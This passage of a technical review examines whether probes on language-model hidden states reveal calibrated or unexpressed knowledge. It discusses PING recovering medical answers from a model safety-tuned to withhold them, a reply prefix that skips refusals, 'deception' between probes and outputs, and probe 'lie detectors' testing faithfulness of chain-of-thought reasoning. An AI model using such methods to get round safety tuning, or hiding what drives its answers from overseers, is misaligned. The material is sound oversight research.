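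Burns and colleagues took a more radical approach later in 2022 and tried to find knowledge in hidden states without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), presents each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It then fits a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, by minimising

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

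The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. If a probe fitted this way separates true answers from false ones, it can't have learned the difference from labels. This makes CCS an important precedent for the view that models hold knowledge they don't express.

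Properties other than truth can also satisfy this loss. A probe that detects what most people believe would do equally well, since most people who accept a statement reject its negation. Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for fitting such probes, cite several critiques and accept that unsupervised methods still face challenges. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, test one possible weakness by checking whether a model's hidden states stay consistent when a statement's polarity is reversed.

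*Still no lie detector for LLMs* also develops a philosophical objection. We can inspect every number inside a language model, but we don't know what those numbers mean, so it is unclear when a pattern among them counts as a belief. The essay notes that economists and psychologists have a similar problem when they infer people's beliefs from experiments. Most claims about probes can still hold if "knowledge" just means information that helps predict the right answer.

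CCS offers little support for the further claim that this knowledge is *calibrated*. The second term of its loss is lowest when one of the two probabilities is 0, and the first term is then lowest when the other is 1. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty on every question, including those where uncertainty is warranted.

### PING

*Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* claims that probes are both calibrated and resistant to alignment training. Jacob Berkowitz and colleagues in the Tatonetti Lab, a biomedical research group at Cedars-Sinai, posted it to the preprint server medRxiv in September 2025. They tested PING on MMLU and on MedMCQA, a large set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. According to the abstract, PING matched or exceeded the accuracy of the models' generated answers, and its ECE was up to 96%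 lower.

Berkowitz and colleagues then tested a model that had been safety-tuned to withhold medical information. Its generative accuracy on MedMCQA was zero, but PING recovered 87% of the lost performance. They conclude that the information still exists in the model's hidden states.

The documentation for Tatonetti Lab's *Pingkit*, the accompanying software, explains how such a probe works in practice. Its main example uses MMLU and Gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned model from Google with 42 layers:

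1. Put each question into the model's chat format and begin the model's reply with "Answer:".
2. Run the prompt through the model and average the hidden states of its tokens at layer 35.
3. Draw 5,000 questions for training, keeping the mix of right answers (A to D) the same as in the full set, and leave the rest for testing.
4. Train a classifier to predict the right option, using a fifth of the training questions to decide when to stop.

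This is an answer probe, so its answer can differ from the model's. Both systems answer the same questions, and expected calibration error compares each one's confidence with the accuracy of its own answers. A lower error for the probe therefore does not directly measure whether it can detect the model's mistakes.

The classifier is also not linear. *Pingkit* includes a small MLP, which is the default, and a convolutional network that can combine several layers. The software targets about five parameters per training example but keeps the MLP's first layer at least 16 units wide. Gemma's hidden states have 3,584 entries, so even at 16 units that layer would have about 57,000 weights, compared with about 14,000 for a linear probe with four options. A later release from the Tatonetti Lab lets users supply their own classifier, which could be a linear probe, but results from the default settings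 would not show that the information is encoded linearly.

The documentation describes no separate recalibration step, so the MLP's calibration would have to come from minimising log loss on labelled questions. By default, the software stops training based on AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. The example uses validation loss instead, which makes more sense for anyone who needs accurate probabilities.

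Nothing in the documentation ties the example to a published result, so these details can't reliably fill the gaps in the preprint's abstract. The abstract does not give the models, the layers or the number of training questions. It also does not state whether Berkowitz and colleagues recalibrated the model's outputs before comparing them with PING, which makes the 96% figure hard to interpret. That figure is the largest reduction they found, and the abstract gives no average. Very large reductions are also possible without using hidden states, since temperature scaling alone cut the ECE of Guo and colleagues' image classifier by 92%.

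### What the safety-tuned model shows

We would expect a model that had merely forgotten medicine to score about 25% by guessing at random among four options. The tuned model scored zero, almost certainly because it refused or avoided the questions and the scoring counted those replies as wrong. The experiment therefore tests whether a model that will not answer still has the information needed to answer.

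The 87% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it seems to use zero as its starting point. Suppose that the model scored 60% before safety tuning. Recovering 87% of that would mean a score of 0.87 × 60% = 52%. But someone who knew no medicine could guess their way to 25%, and by the same measure would have "recovered" 42% of the lost performance. It makes more sense to count only accuracy above chance:

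(52.2 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 78%.

Kadavath and colleagues used the same correction to compare accuracy across tasks, mapping chance to 0 and perfect accuracy to 1. The abstract does not give the original model's accuracy, so the table shows how the result would change with different assumed values.

| Accuracy before safety tuning | Probe accuracy at 87% recovery | "Recovery" from guessing alone | Recovery above chance |
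|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 63% | 65% |
| 50% | 44% | 50% | 74% |
| 60% | 52% | 42% | 78% |
| 70% | 61% | 36% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% | 31% | 81% |

If Berkowitz and colleagues had already corrected for chance, the probe in the 60% case would instead score 25 + 0.87 × 35 = 55%. Whether or not they did, the probe recovers most of the original model's above-chance accuracy unless that model was close to guessing. A fitted probe's baseline may also be slightly above 25%, because the probe can learn from the labels if one letter is correct more often than the others.

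Instead of reading the hidden states, it may be enough to pick whichever of the letters A to D has the highest output probability, even if the model would go on to refuse. This simpler method would select option B in the earlier example of a refusal. If it also recovered most of the lost accuracy, that would show that safety tuning had left the knowledge in place, but it would give no special reason to use a probe. The abstract mentions only generative accuracy.

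The prompt could matter for a similar reason. *Pingkit*'s example begins the model's reply with "Answer:", which takes the model past the point where a refusal would normally start. If PING used this prefix but the safety-tuned model generated its replies without it, the prompt would account for some of the difference.

It is also unclear which model's hidden states Berkowitz and colleagues used to fit the probe. The result is persistence by refitting if they used the safety-tuned model's, and persistence by transfer, which would be a stronger finding, if they used the original model's. It seems more likely that they refitted the probe, since the software does this when given a new model, but this is a guess.

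The probe can only choose among options that someone else has written. It cannot explain a treatment or suggest a dose that isn't on the list, so it does not undo the safety tuning in general.

Comparing probes on the original and safety-tuned models would more fairly measure what safety tuning removed. Berkowitz and colleagues found that PING sometimes beats generation, so a probe on the original model might score 65% when the model's generated answers score 60%. If a probe on the tuned model scored 52%, the drop between probes would be 13 points, but comparing the tuned model's probe with the original model's generated answers would show a drop of only eight.

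The 87% figure also concerns accuracy, and the abstract gives no ECE for the safety-tuned model. As summarised there, the medical experiment is evidence that knowledge persists through safety tuning, but not that calibration does.

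## The view that the training labels supply the calibration

A probe's probabilities can be well calibrated even if nothing inside the model resembles a probability of being right. Suppose a lenient grader accepts 70% of a model's answers and a strict grader accepts 60% of the same answers. If a researcher fits one logistic probe to each set of labels, without a penalty on the weights, the average predictions on the training answers will be exactly 70% and 60%. The hidden states are identical, so the difference can only come from the labels.

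On the sceptical view, probe calibration in general comes from the training labels. Hidden states may help to rank answers by reliability, but the labels determine the probability assigned to each rank.

### Why a fitted probe is calibrated on its training data

The exact match follows from how logistic regression works. For a training example with label y and prediction p = sigmoid(z), the log loss changes with the logit z at the rate

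(p − y)/(p(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) = p − y.

The first factor is the slope of the loss with respect to p, and the second is the slope of the sigmoid. A small increase in the bias b raises every logit equally, so it changes the total loss at the rate Σ(p − y). At the minimum this rate must be zero, or else a small change in b would reduce the loss further. The same reasoning applies to each weight w(k), which multiplies entry h(k) of the hidden state. At its optimum, an unpenalised probe therefore satisfies

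Σ (y − p) = 0 and Σ h(k)(y − p) = 0 for every k,

with both sums running over the training examples.

The first equation means that the average prediction equals the share of right answers. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2022), a guide for actuaries, calls this the balance property. The property would hold even if the hidden states were random numbers.

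The second equation extends the match to groups of questions. Suppose a model gets 450 of 500 biology questions right but 150 of 500 law questions, and the probe's only input is 1 for law and 0 for biology. The best fit has b = 2.20 and a weight of −3.04, so the probe predicts a 90% chance of a correct answer for every biology question and 30% for every law question. On these questions it has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.81. But it has learned only the model's success rate in each subject, which anyone could calculate from the graded answers without looking inside the model.

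The logit z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias, so the two equations also imply that Σ z(y − p) = 0. Platt scaling on the same data would therefore return a = 1 and b = 0 and leave the predictions unchanged. In effect, a logistic probe is already Platt-scaled on its training data, unlike a model's raw confidence.

None of this guarantees perfect calibration, which Fissler and colleagues distinguish from a match on average. If the probability of success isn't a sigmoid function of the logit, some of a probe's predictions can be too high and others too low while the averages still match.

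### What changes on new data

The equations hold only on the training examples. The averages should still roughly match on new questions of the same kind if there is plenty of training data, but they may not if the probe has thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples. Such a probe can usually separate the training labels perfectly, and without a penalty its weights grow without limit. Every training prediction approaches 0 or 1 and every residual approaches zero, so the probe looks perfectly calibrated on the training data but will be badly overconfident on other data.

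*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) found that when the labels followed a logistic model, the calibration error of unpenalised logistic regression shrank roughly in proportion to 1/α, where α is the number of examples per input dimension. When the labels followed a slightly different curve, logistic regression could not be calibrated at every confidence level, however much data it had.

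A penalty on large weights works in the opposite direction. If the researcher adds (λ/2)Σw(k)² to the total loss but leaves the bias unpenalised, the average prediction still matches, but the second equation becomes

Σ h(k)(y − p) = λw(k).

Multiplying each equation by w(k) and adding the results gives Σ z(y − p) = λΣw(k)², which is positive unless all the weights are zero. Answers with high logits are then right more often than the probe predicts, and answers with low logits less often. The probe is therefore underconfident on its training data, which helps offset overconfidence on new data. Researchers usually choose λ by checking predictions against held-out labels, so the labels help with calibration a second time.

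A probe's lower ECE than the model's raw confidence therefore doesn't show that the model represented the right probability internally. This applies to the ECE reductions reported for PING, unless the raw outputs had also been fitted to labels.

The labels can't explain everything, though, because they aren't available for new questions. A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones on held-out data must be getting useful information from the hidden states. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that the information is unexpressed knowledge. The probe may have learned the task itself, learned which questions look hard, or recovered confidence that the output already shows, and researchers have controls for each of these possibilities.

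### Random-label control tasks

Hidden states preserve so much of the input that a flexible probe with enough data can learn tasks the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each distinct word was randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it wherever the word occurred. Nothing about English predicts these random tags, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

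| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the meaningless one. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of what ELMo had learned. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone can also mislead. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

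Later papers questioned the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the model had random weights. Control accuracy thus depends on both the probe and how easily the hidden states reveal which word is present. In practice, the choice of control may matter less than these objections suggest. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared selectivity with an alternative based on "control functions" and found that the two largely agreed.

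The method also needs adapting for correctness probes, because exam questions don't recur the way words do. Giving each question its own random label would just repeat the shuffled-label test. A closer equivalent would be to give all questions about the same drug or person the same random label, then test the probe on new questions about the same drugs and people. High accuracy would show that the probe can store a separate success rate for each topic.

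### Baselines that use only the question

A probe that has learned which questions are hard may work as well without the model's hidden states. Researchers can check this by fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. The untrained network's hidden states still vary with the words in the question, but they contain nothing learned from data. A sentence embedding, a vector that a separate model computes to summarise a text, is a tougher baseline because it reflects a lot about language and subject matter but nothing about the model under study.

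When probes predict correctness, their advantage over such baselines can be very small. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with several baselines built from the prompt, including one that was given the question's category. The probe scored 2.4 percentage points higher than the best baseline overall and 2.5 points lower on obscure questions, both within the variation between test splits. When the target was whether the model would refuse or make something up, the probe's advantage was 7.4 points, well outside that variation.

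The paper's explanation is that the model's own computation produces a refusal, so its hidden states must at some point encode the difference between refusing and answering. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent correctness.

Other papers report larger margins, but against weaker baselines or for different targets. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length alone. Prompt length is a crude measure of difficulty, and a classifier that read the whole prompt might have closed much of the gap. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did use sentence embeddings, on 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. Its probes were 79% accurate and the text baselines about 62%. But the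 probes predicted which capabilities a query calls for, and a sceptic would expect hidden states to predict this well because it is a property of the query.

A stricter test uses another language model as the baseline. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tries to predict one model's correctness from a different model's hidden states on the same question. Information that both models' hidden states share is "public" information about the question, so only an advantage from using the model's own hidden states would be evidence of private knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models and found a small advantage of this kind.

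### Controlling for output confidence

The remaining possibility is that a probe mostly recovers information already in the output probabilities. A researcher can test this by fitting a second probe to the output probabilities alone, using the same labels, and comparing its predictions with those of the probe fitted to the hidden states.

Controlling for the question at the same time helps. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly, and predicted correctness before the model stated its answer. Adding hidden states to log-probabilities alone improved prediction a lot. But log-probabilities combined with six features of the question reached an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states' 0.683. Adding hidden states to that combined baseline raised AUROC by about 0.05, a gain that counted as unresolved under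 the analysis plan fixed in advance.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, tested the overlap with confidence on a wider range of models. The target was the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, which is the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Carmichael measured the rank correlation between this loss and a linear probe's score, then removed the part that the maximum softmax probability (the highest probability the model gave to any next token) could account for.

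| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| The same, plus length of the hidden-state vector | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| The same, plus entropy of the output probabilities | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

In an earlier version of the paper, the correlation for GPT-2 was 0.549 with no controls and 0.282 after controlling for both maximum probability and vector length. Across 14 models, these two controls removed 60% of the correlation on average. Some overlap between the loss and the confidence is inevitable because both come from the same output probabilities. The share removed could be quite different for a probe that predicts whether whole answers are right.

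The remaining correlation is not just noise, since the GPT-2 probe's controlled correlation was only 0.014 with shuffled labels. Carmichael also fitted a small neural network to GPT-2's last layer and controlled for that network's predictions of the loss. This roughly halved the probe's remaining correlation at layer 8, from 0.288 to 0.140, so the middle layer held information that this network did not recover from the last layer.

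In some models, though, very little correlation was left at any layer. The controlled correlation was 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.093 for Llama 3.1 8B, and about 0.10 for Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. More flexible probes helped only slightly. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had a correlation of 0.314 early in pretraining but finished at 0.106, even though its next-token predictions kept improving. Despite the paper's title, architecture isn't the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B has the same broad layout as Llama 3.1 8B and had a correlation of 0.313. Whether a model holds knowledge about its errors that it doesn't express therefore has to be established separately for each model.

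### When probes and outputs disagree

The sceptical reading goes back at least to 2023. Several researchers had interpreted disagreements between probes and outputs as something like lying, with the model "knowing" one answer and giving another. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) checked how often the disagreements fit that description. They tested two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no search questions (BoolQ), science questions with two options (SciQ) and true-or-false claims (CREAK). Their linear probe used the hidden state after a proposed answer to predict whether that answer was right.

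Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the output into three main kinds. In "confabulation", the output gives a wrong answer high probability, while the probe's probability is close to even. In "heterogeneity", the probe is more accurate on some questions and the output on others. In "deception", both give their answers high probability and only the probe is right, although Liu and colleagues stress that they don't use the word to imply intent.

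"Deception" was rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the output was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse. It was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors of its own. The table gives accuracy, including that of a weighted average of the probe's and the output's probabilities. Liu and colleagues chose the weight using 500 validation examples. A dash means that averaging did not improve on the probe.

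| Dataset and model | Output | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The large gaps on CREAK are somewhat suspect, because the outputs were barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and thought that better prompts probably existed, especially for CREAK.

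GPT-J's probe was also much better calibrated than the model's outputs. Liu and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the probe had been trained on many labelled examples and the model had seen none. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on question-and-answer pairs, its outputs beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, though the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Fine-tuning changes far more than recalibration does, but the result suggests much of the probe's advantage came from access to labels.

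The weighted average improved on the probe in four of six cases, by up to 1.9 points, so the outputs contained some information that the probe missed. Liu and colleagues conclude that some information must be encoded nonlinearly. That doesn't quite follow, because the output depends on the hidden state before the answer, while the probe reads the one after it.

### What the remainder is worth

Defenders of probes can accept most of this and still point out that if hidden states improve predictions after controlling for output confidence, they contain information that those measures of confidence lack. Carmichael's results support this for most of the models tested. But this extra information could be about the question, and an outside classifier would also pick it up, so it is weaker evidence for private knowledge.

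Someone who only wants to know which answers to check by hand may not care where the calibration comes from. If labelled examples are available and the new questions resemble them, a calibrated probe is useful whether or not the model itself represents how likely its answers are to be correct. The baselines still matter here, because a classifier given only the question might work as well without access to the model's internals.

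The practical gain can also be small. Carmichael applied the Wikipedia-trained probes to three question-answering datasets and flagged the 20% of answers that looked most doubtful. In seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, the probe caught errors that confidence missed, and these made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors. Flagging 20% of answers at random might have done about as well. It would catch about a fifth of the errors that confidence missed, which is about 13% of all errors if confidence caught a third of them. Carmichael did not compute this baseline for the three datasets. When models confidently repeated common falsehoods, the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57, close to chance. However, these probes were trained on next-token loss, and probes trained on graded answers might do better.

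## Whether probes still win when outputs are recalibrated with the same labels

A probe is fitted to hidden states using labelled examples, which the model's raw confidence does not use. For a fair comparison, the researcher uses the same examples to fit a recalibration map to that confidence, then scores the probe and the recalibrated confidence on new questions.

The scores should include ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. AUROC is the most useful in studies that did not recalibrate the outputs, because recalibration can close a large gap in ECE but hardly changes how answers are ranked. A probe that ranks answers better than the model's stated confidence will keep that advantage once both are calibrated, and should usually have the better Brier score too.

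Even with equal labels, the probe has the harder task when examples are scarce, because it has far more weights to estimate.

### Results with recalibrated outputs

Yang and colleagues ran the closest test to this one. They used three open models: Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Their seven datasets cover factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA), mathematics (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and exams (MMLU and GPQA). Before the model answered a question, each method had to predict the model's success rate over 100 answers to it.

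Yang and colleagues applied isotonic regression, fitted on the probe's training questions, to verbalized confidence and P(True). The probe's input was the hidden state of the last prompt token, averaged over all layers.

The table averages their results over the seven datasets. Each cell gives the Brier score, the ECE, and the rank correlation between confidence and success rate, for which higher is better. The rank correlation replaces AUROC, which requires each answer to be either right or wrong.

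| Confidence | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, raw | 0.184 / 0.228 / 0.21 | 0.238 / 0.278 / 0.16 | 0.085 / 0.122 / 0.49 |
| Verbalized, recalibrated | 0.098 / 0.043 / 0.20 | 0.099 / 0.053 / 0.17 | 0.053 / 0.032 / 0.49 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 0.099 / 0.058 / 0.20 | 0.087 / 0.046 / 0.32 | 0.072 / 0.042 / 0.18 |
| Linear probe | 0.073 / 0.038 / 0.49 | 0.078 / 0.045 / 0.40 | 0.073 / 0.065 / 0.36 |

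For Olmo and Qwen, recalibration removed about 97% of the ECE gap between verbalized confidence and the probe. It removed less of the gap in Brier score, 78% for Olmo and 87% for Qwen, because the probe was much better at ranking questions. The labels explain nearly all of the probe's advantage in calibration, but the hidden states still provide information that neither recalibrated output does.

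For gpt-oss-20b, however, recalibrated verbalized confidence beat the probe on all three measures, and even raw verbalized confidence ranked questions better than the probe did. One likely reason is that gpt-oss-20b can reason through part of the problem before it states a confidence, while the probe reads the hidden state before any reasoning. A probe that read the hidden state at the end of that reasoning might have done better, but it would have taken more compute to run.

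Across the 21 combinations of model and dataset, the probe had the best Brier score in 12 (all seven for Olmo, five for Qwen and none for gpt-oss-20b) and the best ECE in only six. Some of these wins are weak evidence for the probe. The models answered only 2% to 4% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so a method that always predicts a very low success rate does well, and Olmo's probe won there with a score of 0.0130 against 0.0138. The AIME test set has just 90 questions. Yang and colleagues checked that their scores were stable when they sampled fewer answers per question, but that check doesn't show how much the scores would change with different questions.

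On GPQA, with only 348 training questions, Qwen's probe had a Brier score of 0.157, worse than the 0.135 for recalibrated verbalized confidence. Both signals were nearly uninformative, with rank correlations of −0.01 for the probe and 0.08 for verbalized confidence. Isotonic regression turns a signal that weak into a nearly constant prediction, so the probe was probably worse than a single fixed probability. Scarce labels aren't the whole explanation, since Olmo's probe had the same number and a correlation of 0.40.

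Yang and colleagues also measured agreement across 20 sampled answers but did not recalibrate it, so the comparison lacks a strong competitor. Even without labels, this agreement measure had a lower Brier score than the probe in 12 of the 21 combinations. Sampling 20 answers takes far too much compute for many uses, but it gives a better idea of how much the probe misses.

Sarfati and colleagues also recalibrated the outputs in a test on mathematics. They fitted probes on 3,999 problems from the MATH dataset, using the hidden state at the last token before the final answer. The test set had 580 answers to 145 harder competition problems. They compared the probes with token probabilities and verbalized confidence, both raw and after isotonic regression.

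For the standard Qwen3-8B, the probe won clearly. Its AUROC was 0.894, against 0.752 for the best baseline, and its ECE was 0.083 against 0.270. But this model only had to solve the problems, so the baselines did not include verbalized confidence. The comparison was closer for a version trained with DCPO, which rewards stated confidence separately from correctness. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865, but recalibrated verbalized confidence had the lower ECE, at 0.125 against 0.143. (The paper gives this difference as 0.040, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.074, although the two printed values differ by only 0.018.)

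The competition problems differ from the training problems, which makes calibration harder for both methods. On test problems from MATH, recalibrated verbalized confidence could again beat the probe on ECE. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the probes are useful for spotting wrong answers, and that the best source of calibrated probabilities depends on the case. The test nearly meets the fair standard, but it lacks Brier scores, which would show whether the gain in ranking outweighs the loss in calibration.

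### Results when only the probe had labels

Most other studies leave the outputs uncalibrated. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that read two responses to a prompt, reason about them and pick the better one. Developers use these judges to rank other models and to supply rewards during training, so it helps to know which verdicts to trust.

They fitted a linear probe to the last token's hidden state in a middle layer, using 4,000 labelled verdicts. Half were about questions with checkable answers, and half were about which response people preferred. They trained the probe to minimise the Brier score and clipped its predictions to between 0 and 1. The baselines were verbalized confidence and two measures of agreement across ten sampled verdicts.

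Their main measure is the Kuiper statistic, which avoids ECE's bins. It sorts the n predictions from least to most confident and keeps a running total:

C(k) = (1/n) Σ S(j) × (R(j) − S(j)), summed over the first k predictions.

S(j) is the confidence in verdict j, and R(j) is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The statistic is the highest value of the running total minus the lowest, including the starting value of 0. A long stretch of overconfident verdicts lowers the total and so increases the statistic. The extra factor S(j) gives more weight to confident verdicts.

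For judges based on Llama, Meta's family of open models, the probe's Kuiper statistic was 70% to 92% lower than the sampling methods' on questions with checkable answers. For the 70-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.017, against 0.211 for one of the sampling methods. On human preferences, the improvement for the 8-billion-parameter judge was smaller, about 59%. For judges based on Qwen, sampling did about as well as the probe on human preferences but took roughly ten times the computation. Radharapu and colleagues did not test recalibrating the judge's stated confidence, which would also avoid that extra computation.

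Sarfati and colleagues made a similar comparison for forecasts of real events. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answered 302 questions ten times each, usually with up to five news articles in the prompt. It was right about 37% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 50%. They also tested Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air without tuning them for forecasting. For each, they fitted probes on 11,835 attempts at 3,945 questions, chose among the probes using 1,930 validation attempts, and tested on another 2,960 attempts.

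The table shows both groups of results. The figures for judges come from JudgeBench, a set of 620 response pairs that Radharapu and colleagues did not use for training. J1 marks a judge trained specifically for judging. In each cell, the first number is for raw verbalized confidence and the second is for the probe.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B judge | 0.188 / 0.119 | 0.468 / 0.524 |
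| Llama 70B judge | 0.145 / 0.077 | 0.580 / 0.581 |
| Qwen 32B judge | 0.107 / 0.059 | 0.692 / 0.712 |
| J1 Llama 8B judge | 0.263 / 0.135 | 0.535 / 0.554 |
| J1 Llama 70B judge | 0.155 / 0.074 | 0.620 / 0.632 |
| J1 Qwen 32B judge | 0.113 / 0.048 | 0.689 / 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-20b judge | 0.127 / 0.126 | 0.645 / 0.620 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 / 0.044 | 0.758 / 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 / 0.054 | 0.669 / 0.768 |
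| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 / 0.102 | 0.691 / 0.783 |

The probe's ECE was much lower than that of verbalized confidence for six of the seven judges, but its AUROC was within 0.02 of verbalized confidence for five of the seven. The probe was hardly better at distinguishing correct verdicts from wrong ones. Its main advantage was better calibration, which recalibrating verbalized confidence with the same 4,000 labels could probably have achieved.

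A probe calibrated on harder questions can be poorly calibrated on easier ones. On RewardBench, a collection of easier comparisons, the probe had a higher ECE than raw verbalized confidence for all eight judges in the study. J1 Llama 8B was right on 54% to 72% of verdicts in the various parts of the training collection, but on 84% in RewardBench, where its probe had an ECE of 0.190, against 0.007 for verbalized confidence. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and point out that the judges' usual overconfidence happens to suit easy questions. We would also expect this result if the labels supply the calibration, since a probe trained on many wrong verdicts will predict more of them. Verbalized confidence recalibrated with the same labels might have had the same problem.

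### What the forecasting results add

Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Its forecasts at about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. Isotonic regression could correct this by mapping 93% to 70% and 75% to 44%. Since the probe and the stated confidence rank forecasts equally well, there is little reason to think the probe would still win after that correction. The stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.190, but Sarfati and colleagues show the probe's score only as a colour on a heat map, which makes the two harder to compare.

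The probe's ECE of 0.044 may also be slightly too low. The paper explains the choice of a covariance probe at layer 21 by its performance in a grid of results, which uses the same test questions as the final score. With 756 combinations to choose from, some of the probe's advantage could be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much of the signal reflects what the model knows. Probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. At that point the probe gets the same input for all ten attempts at a question, so it can only distinguish between questions. Forecasts were right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and only 26% to 33% when they did not. A probe could therefore do well by detecting signs that the articles contain a good candidate answer. A classifier given only the question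 and the articles might detect them too, but Sarfati and colleagues report no such baseline.

The GLM results are stronger evidence for probes, because recalibration would not remove the AUROC advantage of about 0.1. But the models sometimes wrote down an answer or a probability partway through their reasoning, and the probe could use it. For GLM-4.7-Flash, Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 423 attempts that had a usable stated confidence and whose reasoning did not reveal the answer. The probe's AUROC advantage fell to 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111). For GLM-4.5-Air, the advantage was 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) on the 1,747 attempts that did not state a probability during the reasoning.

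Probes fitted on shuffled labels performed close to chance, and the length of the reasoning did not explain the GLM-4.5-Air result. That result is therefore the best evidence in this group that hidden states contain information missing from the stated confidence. The evidence for GLM-4.7-Flash is mainly about calibration, as the paper acknowledges, and that model's stated confidence was never recalibrated with labels.

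Probes may help less when a model has been tuned for forecasting. Across the three forecasting models, the probes had similar AUROCs, between 0.756 and 0.783, although the data were not identical. The AUROC of stated confidence varied more, from 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash to 0.758 for the model tuned for forecasting. Perhaps that tuning taught the model to express information that the GLM models compute but leave out of their answers. That would support the view that models hold unexpressed knowledge, but it would also mean that suitable training can remove much of the need for a probe. Comparing probes and stated confidence in the same model before and after forecasting training would test this directly.

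*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also found that probes had a ranking advantage over verbalized confidence. Averaged across five open models, probes that read hidden states after the answer had an AUROC higher by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic. Their ECE was lower by 0.17, 0.06 and 0.18, but the verbalized confidence was again not recalibrated.

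### Probes as a check on written reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether Eternis-Forecaster's chain of thought reflects the evidence that drives its forecasts. In each of 1,303 trials, they removed one news article and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the originals. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 trials. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between repeated runs.

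The chain of thought was more revealing when the prompts contained misleading evidence. Each of 489 prompts included one fabricated article. The model accepted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

The researchers call their probe a "lie detector" because its output shifted even when the reasoning did not. Across both experiments, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases. When removing an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, the figure was 79%. But the name overstates what the probe can do, because an auditor has to run the model with and without the article to see the probe's output shift, and those two runs already show the change in the stated probability. The results show that the probe and the stated forecast respond to much of the same evidence, which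 fits their nearly identical AUROCs.

### Linear and non-linear probes

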